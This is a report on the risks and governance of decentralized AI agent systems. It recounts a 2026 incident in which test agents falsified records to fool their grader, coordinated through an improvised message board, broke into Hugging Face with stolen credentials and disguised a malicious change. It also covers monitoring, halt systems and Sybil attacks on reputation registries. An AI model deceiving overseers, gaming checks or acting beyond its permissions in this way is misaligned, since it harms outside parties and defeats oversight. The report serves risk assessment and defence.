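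In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had falsified parts of the record to make some of their actions look different from what they had done. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. But the true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one agent known to have done this, and a more skilful change might leave no trace.

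OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent figure, unless the two findings concern different records or the logs accurately preserved false results. In either case, an investigator needs a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a log on the machine that received its commands.

The amount of material was an even greater obstacle. The board received about nine messages a minute, day and night, for more than five days. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If the average was only two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one. All 1,300 would take

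1,300 × 100 = 130,000 hours,

or 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in model use, or about $300 a transcript. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

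The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first AI analyst didn't make clear in its account that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

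The investigation was easier because the agents hardly tried to disguise their reasoning and often wrote openly about deceiving the grader. In a mesh, each owner would have at most its own agents' reasoning and might not want to share it. Even in this investigation, OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts to protect its intellectual property.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and it had several warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk and colleagues.

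| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded a shared service, then set up a new message board | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old board, and resumed testing on July 7 |
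| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack |
| July 23–29 | No further activity reported | OpenAI shut down the model family behind most of the attack, finding one last version on July 29 |

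The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. The people who responded to it knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. So the failure was partly due to poor judgement and communication inside a single company. OpenAI also took ten days from the July 19 alert to find and shut down every version of the model, which suggests that it had no complete, up-to-date list of what was running.

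Anderson writes that OpenAI had "intentionally disabled" its monitoring for these tests. OpenAI says its monitors of agents' reasoning "did not run" on them. Either way, the company had some visibility, because its security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19.

OpenAI calculates that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents were open about their plans. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so the calculation probably overstates how well the current monitors would have done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff chose to let the test run.

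### What one company's failure proves about a mesh

The agents worked much like a mesh, but one company owned all of them, along with the models and the computers, and it stopped them once it understood what they were doing. The incident therefore gives more reason to doubt that agents are isolated than to doubt that anyone can govern a mesh. An assessor who treats agents as separate because nobody meant to connect them should test whether the agents can leave each other messages in anything they share.

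A pessimist could reply that if a company with full authority took more than three weeks after an alert to stop its own agents, separate companies would do far worse. This is partly right, because they would face the same flood of messages and false records and would find it harder to share warnings than two teams in one building.

The incident shows what can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect it, because several features made it unusually severe. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have. It later found that the software and instructions of its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The agents also had a strong reason to help each other, because a trick that fooled the grader would help them all, whereas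 a buyer's agent and a seller's agent share fewer interests.

This has also happened with models other than OpenAI's. Anderson describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 cybersecurity tasks, and the model pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The institute could end its own runs, but the accounts and repositories were on another company's website, so later agents could use what earlier ones had left there, even if they never ran at the same time.

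### What a halt system can reach

By November 2026 OpenAI had a much faster shutdown system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if Control Room itself goes down, which is a sensible defense against agents that might attack it, since disabling it would also disable them. However, a fault in Control Room also stops harmless work, and a laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital can.

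The halt itself is now the shortest part of the delay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a serious problem. Staff should then pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At those limits, the total is

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes.

In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. A response within 61 minutes would have prevented most of that spread, but it would have been too late to protect the first credentials, which the agents posted on their board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from Hugging Face.

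Pausing when in doubt is a good rule for an overloaded team, because the agents then stop if an alert goes unanswered. But a team that can investigate five alerts at a time, at 30 minutes each, can clear only ten an hour, and any alerts beyond that will stop work that may be harmless. Monitoring also uses computing power, about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. One company can decide that this is worth paying for, but in a mesh, each owner would pay for monitoring that mostly protects other people.

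Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, so it couldn't stop agents in a mesh that ran on other firms' computers. A similar switch covering OpenAI's customers could stop some of them, because an agent that relies on OpenAI to run its model can't continue without the model's output. It couldn't stop an agent whose owner had downloaded a model and ran it independently.

Suppose a harmful instruction is spreading through a mesh of 1,000 agents. One provider runs the models for 400 of them, a second provider for 300, and the other 300 use downloaded models. If the first provider halts its 400, the remaining 600 carry on. That might still be enough to contain the instruction. With the earlier figures of eight contacts per agent and a 20 percent chance of adoption, each affected agent would have led to 1.6 more. If the halted agents are spread evenly through the mesh, this falls to

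0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96,

and the spread slowly dies out. At a 30 percent chance of adoption, the figure would be 1.44, and the instruction would keep spreading.

The provider would also have to know which agents to halt, or else stop all its customers' agents, including the harmless ones. A halt can look like an ordinary outage to a customer's software, so a company whose agents switch to a second provider during outages would unintentionally undo the halt. Shared circuit breakers could prevent this, but only among the organisations that agree to them.

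Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already made. The July agents left programs running on Hugging Face's computers. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left in OpenAI's own systems and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone who halts a group of agents therefore has to find and delete what they left behind, and in a mesh some of that material will be on other people's machines.

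The owner of those machines can cut off access without knowing who is behind the attack, as Hugging Face did on July 13. But Hugging Face couldn't stop the agents, which spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's systems instead. OpenAI could have stopped them but didn't yet know they were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, but neither company made the connection until July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Only these two companies had to compare records to identify the source of the attack.

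## What can stand in for a central authority

OpenAI and Hugging Face could trace the July attack together because each knew who the other was and had records to compare. Agents that meet as strangers often have neither this knowledge nor such records. Reid and colleagues describe polycentric governance as one alternative for owners who don't want to restrict such agents tightly. Several independent authorities operate in the same domain, and each runs a service that agents can choose to rely on, such as a list of identities or a record of past dealings. Many of these services count agents or their opinions, so they fail if one party can pose as many agents.

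### One agent posing as many

Suppose a seller's agent has cheated both of its customers, and each has left a bad review. The agent then mounts a Sybil attack by registering 40 new identities that all give it good reviews. A buyer's agent now sees 40 good reviews out of 42, or 95 percent. The new identities can also praise each other, so that each appears to have a good record. If the buyer's agent could see that one principal controlled the seller's agent and all 40 identities, it would ignore their reviews and count only the two bad ones.

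Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. The proof covers two ways participants might check identities themselves.

Participants could set a test that uses up resources, such as a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still present 1,000 identities. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve puzzles one after another under different names and gain an unlimited number of identities.

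Participants could instead accept anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. Once a group of attackers holds *q* accepted identities, these can vouch for as many others as they like. Even one weak attacker can exploit the rule if honest participants run their tests at different times. It passes the tests of one group of *q* participants under one name, then those of the next group under another. With *C* honest participants, it gains

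*C* / *q* identities, rounded down.

For 1,000 participants and *q* = 10, that is 100 identities.

Douceur wrote about computers sharing files and storage, but the conditions are even less realistic for agents. A personal assistant on a phone and a swarm in a data centre have very different resources, and copying an agent costs almost nothing. However, the proof shows only that an attack is possible, and the attack may still cost more than it earns.

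Agents can also mistake one source for two even when nobody has created a false identity. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a test in which two agents correctly rejected a manipulative request. They took their agreement as independent confirmation, but both had relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised.

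### Identities tied to principals

The technical parts of an identity system already exist. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a permanent name that leads to a file of public keys. The agent signs its messages with a matching secret key, and anyone can check the signature. This proves that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is. To prove that, the agent needs a verifiable credential, a signed statement from an issuer. For example, a bank might sign a statement that an agent acts for a particular company. A supplier's agent could check the bank's signature instantly, but would still have to trust the bank.

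Reid and colleagues compare the lack of a widely trusted issuer for agents to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated certificates, which became nearly universal. The comparison is encouraging about cost, but it leaves out the hardest part of stopping Sybil attacks, which is making sure that nobody gets a second identity. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, and one person can control hundreds. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that preventing second identities takes a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive and slow in a large system.

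Some projects try to give each person a single credential, for example by scanning irises. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents, which have no bodies and are easy to duplicate. Tying agents to people or companies avoids the problem. One principal can run 500 agents, as long as others can see that all 500 have the same principal. An attacker could still set up shell companies or pay people to lend their names, so this would make false identities more expensive but not eliminate them.

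Identities also need a way to expire. Reid and colleagues note that no decentralised system can reliably notify everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so issuers make credentials short-lived. A thief can use a one-day credential for a day at most. But an agent that runs for a year needs 365 renewals, and an outage at the issuer could lock it out. Until a stolen credential expires, an agent's registration does not prove who is acting through it, as Moltbook's exposed tokens showed.

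Official work is at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre took comments until April 2, 2026 on a project that may demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the project concerns "enterprise environments", where an owner already exists, and NIST's work in this area is not binding. NIST has since started a blog series on the subject. Fisher (2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) set out design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), an official, Doug Cossa, acknowledged that the US government has no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies.

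Internet standards bodies are working on narrower parts of the problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests to a website. The Linux Foundation hosts A2A, which governs how agents communicate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A leaves each application to decide whom to trust.

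Possible issuers include the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) and the FIDO Alliance, which sets sign-in standards. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names both among the groups building identity and approval systems for agents. GLEIF already oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, so it could plausibly tie an agent to a company, though probably not to a private individual.

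### Signed tools and registries

Agents also need to know where their tools come from. A publisher can sign each release of a tool so that agents can detect whether anyone has altered it. A registry can list the releases it has vetted and revoke any that turn out to be harmful. Publishers and registry operators would have to run these checks. Reid and colleagues describe withdrawing bad releases as established practice in related kinds of software, but nobody coordinates withdrawals across all the registries that agents use.

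A signature shows whose key signed a tool, but the tool may still be unsafe because the publisher may be dishonest or a thief may have the key. Revocation also takes effect for an agent only when the agent learns of it. If agents check the registry once a day, they will keep using a revoked tool for 12 hours on average, or 30 minutes if they check hourly. A copy in another registry may stay available indefinitely. Reid and colleagues therefore advise agents to treat the output of any remote tool as untrusted and to strip out anything that looks like an instruction.

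### Reputation records

The largest open trial of reputation for agents is ERC-8004, a set of public registries that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others within days. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single owner can rewrite. Anyone can register an agent or rate one. Xiong and colleagues examined all activity up to May 13 and found that about 173,000 agents had registered, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

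The ratings were very easy to manipulate. The registry accepted almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer could move an agent's average anywhere. To shift an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, the reviewer submits

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Even if the registry had capped ratings at 100, the typical agent would have needed only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. The median fee for submitting a rating ranged from 0.27 cents on the cheapest blockchain to 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

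Using the median rating instead of the average would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but it would not stop an attacker with many false identities. On the blockchain with the lowest fee, an attacker could outnumber 1,552 honest ratings for about $4.

The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, and flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers on each blockchain. A shared source suggests that the same person controls the accounts but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people can have the same first funder. On Base, the blockchain with the highest share of flagged reviewers, removing their ratings left 87 percent of rated agents with no ratings.

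The designers had warned against using raw averages and expected other services to filter the reviewers, but those services had not appeared. Little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments.

Newer designs rely on evidence that costs more to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) rates a seller by whether a chain of past payments links it to sellers the buyer already trusts. The study used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers. But the payments averaged only 9 cents, so the cost in dollars could still be low.

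*AgentValve* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a good score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it. In its scheme, trust between agents has a capacity. If three honest agents each extend $100 of trust to members of an attacker's group, the group can put at most $300 at risk, however many identities it creates. The scheme therefore doesn't need to detect false identities. The drawback is that an honest newcomer has no capacity until someone trusts it.

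Honest agents can also produce inaccurate reputations. Reid and colleagues report that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what others have said about an agent. Harsh judgements can also be unreliable. In an AI Village game with secret saboteurs, one agent thought it had found a coded message in the untidy indentation of GPT-5's code, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Kozobarich found no such message. The agents also voted out another player after a technical fault, and let the vote stand even after an organiser explained the fault.

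A deposit can add a penalty to a bad reputation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that an agent should put down money before it takes on high-stakes work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed

$1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000

to make cheating unprofitable on average. The agents also have to accept the overseer's verdict, which makes it an arbiter for these disputes.

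### Monitoring the whole population

Some dangers are visible only in the pattern of interactions between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose mapping this pattern as a graph, with agents as points and their interactions as lines. Money that circles back to its source could indicate fake trade. A cluster of agents whose links grow dense and stable could be what they call an "intelligence core".

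They worry most that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, so together they can produce a financial report that none could alone. Across enough kinds of work, such a group could match a general intelligence without any member triggering an alarm. Monitors would therefore look for groups that regularly solve problems beyond any single member, especially if they are also accumulating resources.

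The operator of a marketplace could do this on its own platform. In open environments, Reid and colleagues observe, nobody has the necessary vantage point, and methods that work with partial data are at an early stage. A rough calculation shows why volunteers may not be enough. If a random 30 percent of agents report their dealings, an observer sees every link that has a reporting agent at either end:

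1 − 0.7² = 51 percent.

To see a circular payment among three agents in full, the observer needs reports from at least two of them. The chance of that is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22 percent.

In practice it would be lower, because agents that are colluding have every reason not to report.

Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers an inquiry. Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. This makes the monitor harder to evade, but outsiders then have more trouble telling whether it treats everyone fairly.

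### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast, to give people time to work out what is happening. The standard example of a market moving faster than people can react is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar, tiered circuit breakers for agents. If transactions surged, the system could first raise fees or limit how often the busiest agents can act. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the cause.

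Owners can already put limits of this kind on their own agents, and a marketplace can put them on its participants, but no version spans platforms. Financial circuit breakers work across exchanges because regulators require every exchange to obey them. Agents have no equivalent regulator, and Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the relevant operators together.

A pause can also do harm. An attacker who knows what triggers the breaker could set it off to stop a competitor's business. Someone must also decide in advance which activity is essential, since a hospital's order for medicine may look like any other purchase.

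### Designs for a whole system

The most complete proposal, from Tomašev and colleagues in *Virtual Agent Economies*, is a purpose-built market that combines nearly all of these mechanisms. They describe agent economies by whether anyone planned them and by their permeability, or how easily trouble inside can spread to the human economy. They expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy by default. No single actor can change that, because permeability depends on everyone's choices.

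*Distributional AGI Safety* sets out four layers of defence for a planned market: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation, including liability and insurance. Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels. To enter the market, each agent needs an identity in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner.

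Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. The market is useful only because it affects the outside world, and any channel through which it does so could also let harm out. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones, and so lose business to them. Many of the measures still need to be developed.

Reid and colleagues describe Project NANDA, at MIT, as a federated registry in which many institutions, rather than one directory, help agents find one another and record reputation signals such as accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. This fits the web-like system that Singh and colleagues propose. Reid and colleagues warn that because the signals come from agents' reports about one another, agents could collude to distort them, and no operator would be responsible for the resulting score.

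Polycentric governance is looser still, because it needs neither a closed market nor a common registry. An agent could get its identity from one body and check a supplier's record with another. Reid and colleagues argue for building the shared services soon, because they will be much harder to add once large populations of agents depend on something else.

### Restored control or a hidden centre

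Supporters can argue that these services restore a good deal of control without anyone owning the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues think that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because rules can apply to visible transactions instead of opaque reasoning. A service may also need very little power. For example, an issuer that confirms who an agent's principal is doesn't need to read the agent's messages or give it orders.

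The objection is that an issuer with only small powers can still become an arbiter. If every seller demands a credential from the same issuer, that issuer can expel any agent by refusing to renew the agent's credential. Douceur found the same dependence in older systems that seemed to have no central authority. One of them identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for internet addresses had nothing to do with this system, but it would have weakened the system's defence against Sybil attacks.

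Tomašev and colleagues concede that their market needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure". They warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They call for ways to keep the people in charge accountable but don't work out what they would be.

Using several issuers reduces the risk of capture but weakens the protection against false identities. If five issuers each allow one identity per principal and don't compare records, an attacker can get five identities. Five false reviews would still outweigh the two honest ones in the earlier example, but they would hardly matter among 500. If the issuers compare records to remove duplicates, they are acting as one authority for that purpose. The critics are therefore right that a system that has to count participants accurately needs some kind of central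 authority, though that authority need not control anything else.

The services might also restore too little control. Someone who runs a downloaded model can ignore all of them. Participants can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but this protects only the participants. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making such dealings illegal, but governments would have to enforce the ban.

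Capture would be most dangerous for a shared emergency stop, since whoever controlled it could shut down everyone's agents. One precaution is to require three of five independent operators to agree before a general halt. This helps much less if the operators share a weakness, such as the same software or staff, because an attacker could then take over several at once. It would also delay the halt until a third operator agreed.

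## How to carry out a risk assessment for a decentralized system

Shared identity checks, reputation records and emergency stops for agents are still mostly proposals, so a company that deploys agents today has to manage without them. It can follow the ordinary steps of a risk assessment, from setting the scope to monitoring after launch. But those steps rely on the five assumptions, and where an assumption fails, the assessor has to do something different. In practice this means eight changes:

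1. Map the links between agents as well as the agents themselves.
2. Find the governance tier of every link.
3. List the models, tools and data that several agents share.
4. Test the group at several sizes, with faulty and hostile members.
5. Rehearse a halt and time it.
6. Cap what each agent, and the whole group, can spend or change.
7. Name who can act on each remaining risk.
8. Reassess when a new counterparty, model or link appears.

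These changes draw on separate experiments and guidance documents, and nobody has yet tested them as a set.

### Mapping the links

The scope of an ordinary risk assessment lists the agents, tools and data in a system. For a decentralized system, it must also list anything that lets one agent affect another, even if nobody intended it as a connection. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI had set up to work alone, and a list of those agents would not have shown the message board they used.

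Ten purchasing agents that all read and update one stock database form 45 linked pairs, even if they never message each other.

IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor maps every workflow and tracks how untrusted data could move through it. For the purchasing company, the assessor could start with a supplier's product page and find out which agent reads it, where that agent saves its notes and which other agents read them. The path matters most if it reaches an agent that can spend money.

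The map should also include links that an agent could create for itself. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can open new channels while they work, or follow a reference that a counterparty gives them. An agent with three fixed tools has few ways to do this, but an agent that operates a web browser can do almost anything a person could do with one. The assessor should therefore treat such an agent as linked to the open internet.

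A company can reduce the number of links it has to map by blocking some in advance. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents in vendors' software to each vendor's own system by default. Vendors test their agents within their own products but may not have tested everything the agents could do across several platforms.

### Finding the tier of each link

The assessor of a decentralized system should examine each link separately, rather than examine a supplier once and apply the result to everything it provides, as companies often do. For each link, the assessor should record its governance tier, what passes through it, who can cut it, and whether anyone can undo the results. The last of these depends on the tier. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent makes a binding commitment to another organisation, or sends it data, the agent's owner cannot reverse this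 alone.

Assessing each link separately takes longer, but it can show that a single link causes much of the risk. Suppose the purchasing agents deal with each other under the company's rules, buy from sellers under a marketplace's rules, and read product tips on a forum where anyone's agent can post. The forum alone puts the system in the open tier. If the company stops using the forum, the system moves to the federated tier, and the company loses only some product tips.

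Links in different tiers also need different controls. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's guidance, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. When it built an agent called Howard to answer outsiders' questions, it gave Howard a separate set of data, and its employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard reads them. These extra controls are sensible, but the internal agents choose what goes into Howard's data, so if one of them mistakenly includes confidential information, Howard could reveal it. The company expects to stop vetting the messages as Howard improves, and that would be a good time to repeat the assessment.

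### Listing what the agents share

To find common-cause failures, the assessor needs a list showing which agents depend on each component. Most inventories do the reverse and list the components of each agent. If all ten purchasing agents depend on the same model, instruction template or database, that shared component could make them all fail together.

In their 2025 toolkit, Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether agents have the same underlying model, similar extra training and similar instructions. They also describe ways to measure how much the agents' answers differ, but warn that differences in wording can be misleading, because two agents may phrase the same idea differently.

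Comparing agents' decisions is a safer way to check for shared blind spots. In the toolkit's hypothetical example, a bank has five agents that look for fraud. A tester gives all five the same transactions, including types of fraud they have never seen. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but all confidently approve the new ones, they probably share a blind spot.

The company can't run this test on a counterparty's agent without the owner's help, and it may not know which model the agent uses. Reid and colleagues expect many organisations to rely on the same few commercial models. Unless an agreement requires the other side to disclose its model, the assessor should assume it could be the same model as the company's own.

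### Testing the whole group

The tester puts the real agents together in an artificial environment, lets them interact over many rounds and records how they reach their results, instead of checking one agent's final output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a similar approach for agents in general, because an acceptable output can come from an unsafe sequence of actions. For example, a purchasing agent might get a good price by lying to a supplier.

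The agents need the same models, instructions, tools and memory in testing that they will have in use. The tester should also give the task to a single agent. If that agent does as well as the group, the company can use it instead and avoid the risks of a group.

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing: simplified scenarios, a realistic but sealed-off environment, a small pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. The agents can do a little more harm at each stage. If the results of two stages conflict, the company should find out why before it continues.

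IMDA describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in stages. At first, the agency gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It is now extending the agents to other government bodies, and contractors will get them later. The agency's own developers get the new tool connections first.

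Some faults are too rare to wait for, so testers have to introduce them. Reid and colleagues suggest making some agents unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting intermediate results and having tools return contradictory answers. The tester then records whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Because a faulty checker can do more damage than a faulty worker, the tester should test each fault in each role.

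In the 2025 toolkit's manufacturing example, a forecasting agent misreads one sales figure, and the agents for purchasing, production and delivery all act on the mistake. The team introduces the wrong figure in an isolated test and adds up the cost of unneeded materials, overtime and shipping. It then shows the resulting plans to a human manager and times how long the manager takes to find the original error.

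A separate test is needed for how agents respond to hostile members. In a trial reported by IMDA, Google and three Singapore government bodies tested an agent that operates a computer. One of the agent's jobs was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, so the testers created a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. The testers could have missed this if they had used only harmless chatbots.

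Group size affects whether a harmful message spreads. If one in five agents that read the message adopts it, it tends to die out in a group of four where each agent can contact the other three, but it can spread in a group of ten where each can contact the other nine. Testers should therefore test the system at its planned size, at some smaller sizes and at one or more larger sizes, in case agents start more agents.

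A company that trades under a shared agreement can ask for joint tests. Reid and colleagues propose that such agreements require members to take part, and that the members share a test environment. On the open internet, a company has to test with stand-ins for the agents it might meet, and these should include careless and dishonest ones.

The tester also has to repeat each test, because the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a group fails badly in one run out of 200. In 100 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is

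0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61 percent.

If a failure occurs in about 1 of every 200 runs, a tester would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. This is why Reid and colleagues prefer to provoke rare failures deliberately instead of repeating ordinary runs.

### How far to trust the tests

Even a thorough test can mislead. Much of the 2025 toolkit concerns validity, meaning whether a test measures what the tester thinks it does and can support the decision based on it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, and a test of the purchasing agents could lack any of them.

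The tests might leave out shortages and miss the one situation in which the agents all buy at once (content validity). The tester might measure coordination by how often the agents agree, when they could be agreeing on a mistake (construct validity). Good scores in the sealed-off environment might not predict good results in the pilot (criterion validity). Simulated suppliers might be more honest than real ones, or the runs might end before the agents have adapted to each other (external validity). The company might use a weak test to justify a deployment it would otherwise have rejected (consequential validity).

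Pilots are more realistic, but they often involve closer human supervision than the final system will have. The supervisors may correct coordination failures without anyone recording them.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in the simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and use. With a factor of 5, a rate of 2 percent becomes 10 percent. The assessor chooses the factor by judgement, and it should be larger when they have less confidence in the simulation.

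This method also doesn't work if the simulation produces no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. The assessor could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the results. For example, 100 simulated runs are not much evidence, so even if none of them fail, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. A factor of 5 raises this to 15 percent.

Simulations are therefore better at finding faults for the company to fix than at showing that a system is safe. A simulation without failures only justifies moving to the next stage.

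### Rehearsing a halt

The assessor of a decentralized system should test its stop procedure on a group of running agents and time how long they take to stop, whereas an ordinary assessment might only confirm that the procedure exists. Shutdown can be slow even when one company owns everything involved. In July 2026, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down every version of one model, even though it owned them all.

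For the rehearsal, someone plants a fault in a test system without warning the staff on duty. The assessor measures the time from the start of the fault until the staff have noticed it, decided what to do and stopped the last agent. The assessor should also record how long the staff take to cancel unfinished orders and remove any programs that the agents left running.

If people approve the agents' actions, the rehearsal should test these reviewers too. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors into the approval requests, then comparing how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference shows how much their workload reduces their attention.

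Agents that start other agents need extra controls. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an orchestrator also stop every agent it started, and that each agent have a time limit in case the stop signal fails. They also suggest capping the number of agents running at once. Without a cap, an agent close to its time limit could start a replacement.

The stop procedure also has to be out of the agents' reach. A team at UC Berkeley published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. It says that methods designed for single models cannot deal adequately with agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile covers agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude, but Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile's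 controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

A shutdown rule stored in a file that agents can edit works only if they don't change it. One rehearsal should therefore include a test agent that has the same permissions as the real agents and is instructed to keep running.

The company can rehearse less when other organisations are involved. It can ask a marketplace to suspend a test account and time the response, preferably at night or on a weekend. On the open internet, it can practise stopping only its own agents, by disconnecting them.

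### Limiting what the agents can spend or change

Many companies require approval for large payments, but a group of agents can still spend a lot through small ones, as the purchasing agents did when they ordered $54,000 worth of filters. A group therefore needs a limit on its total spending. It may also need limits on the number of records it can change, agents it can start and messages it can send to outsiders.

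Like Reavis, IMDA prefers limits that software enforces. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits an agent that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to the total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against this and other limits, and blocks anything outside them. The ceiling would stop a payroll of twice the normal size, but on its own it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong person.

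### Ten agents under three arrangements

An illustrative calculation shows how much a limit can be worth. Ten purchasing agents share a fault. Each places 20 orders an hour for €200 each, and the fault makes a tenth of the orders worthless. Together they lose

10 × 20 × €200 × 0.1 = €4,000 an hour.

Suppose one company owns all ten agents and stops them after 6 minutes. In a second case, ten companies own one agent each and trade through a marketplace, which takes 2 hours to notice the pattern and suspend the agents. In a third case, the agents operate on the open internet, and the ten owners, who don't know each other, take 24 hours to find the fault and stop their agents. The last column shows the effect of capping each agent's losses at €500.

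| Arrangement | Time to stop | Loss without a cap | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 6 minutes | €400 | €400 |
| Marketplace | 2 hours | €8,000 | €5,000 |
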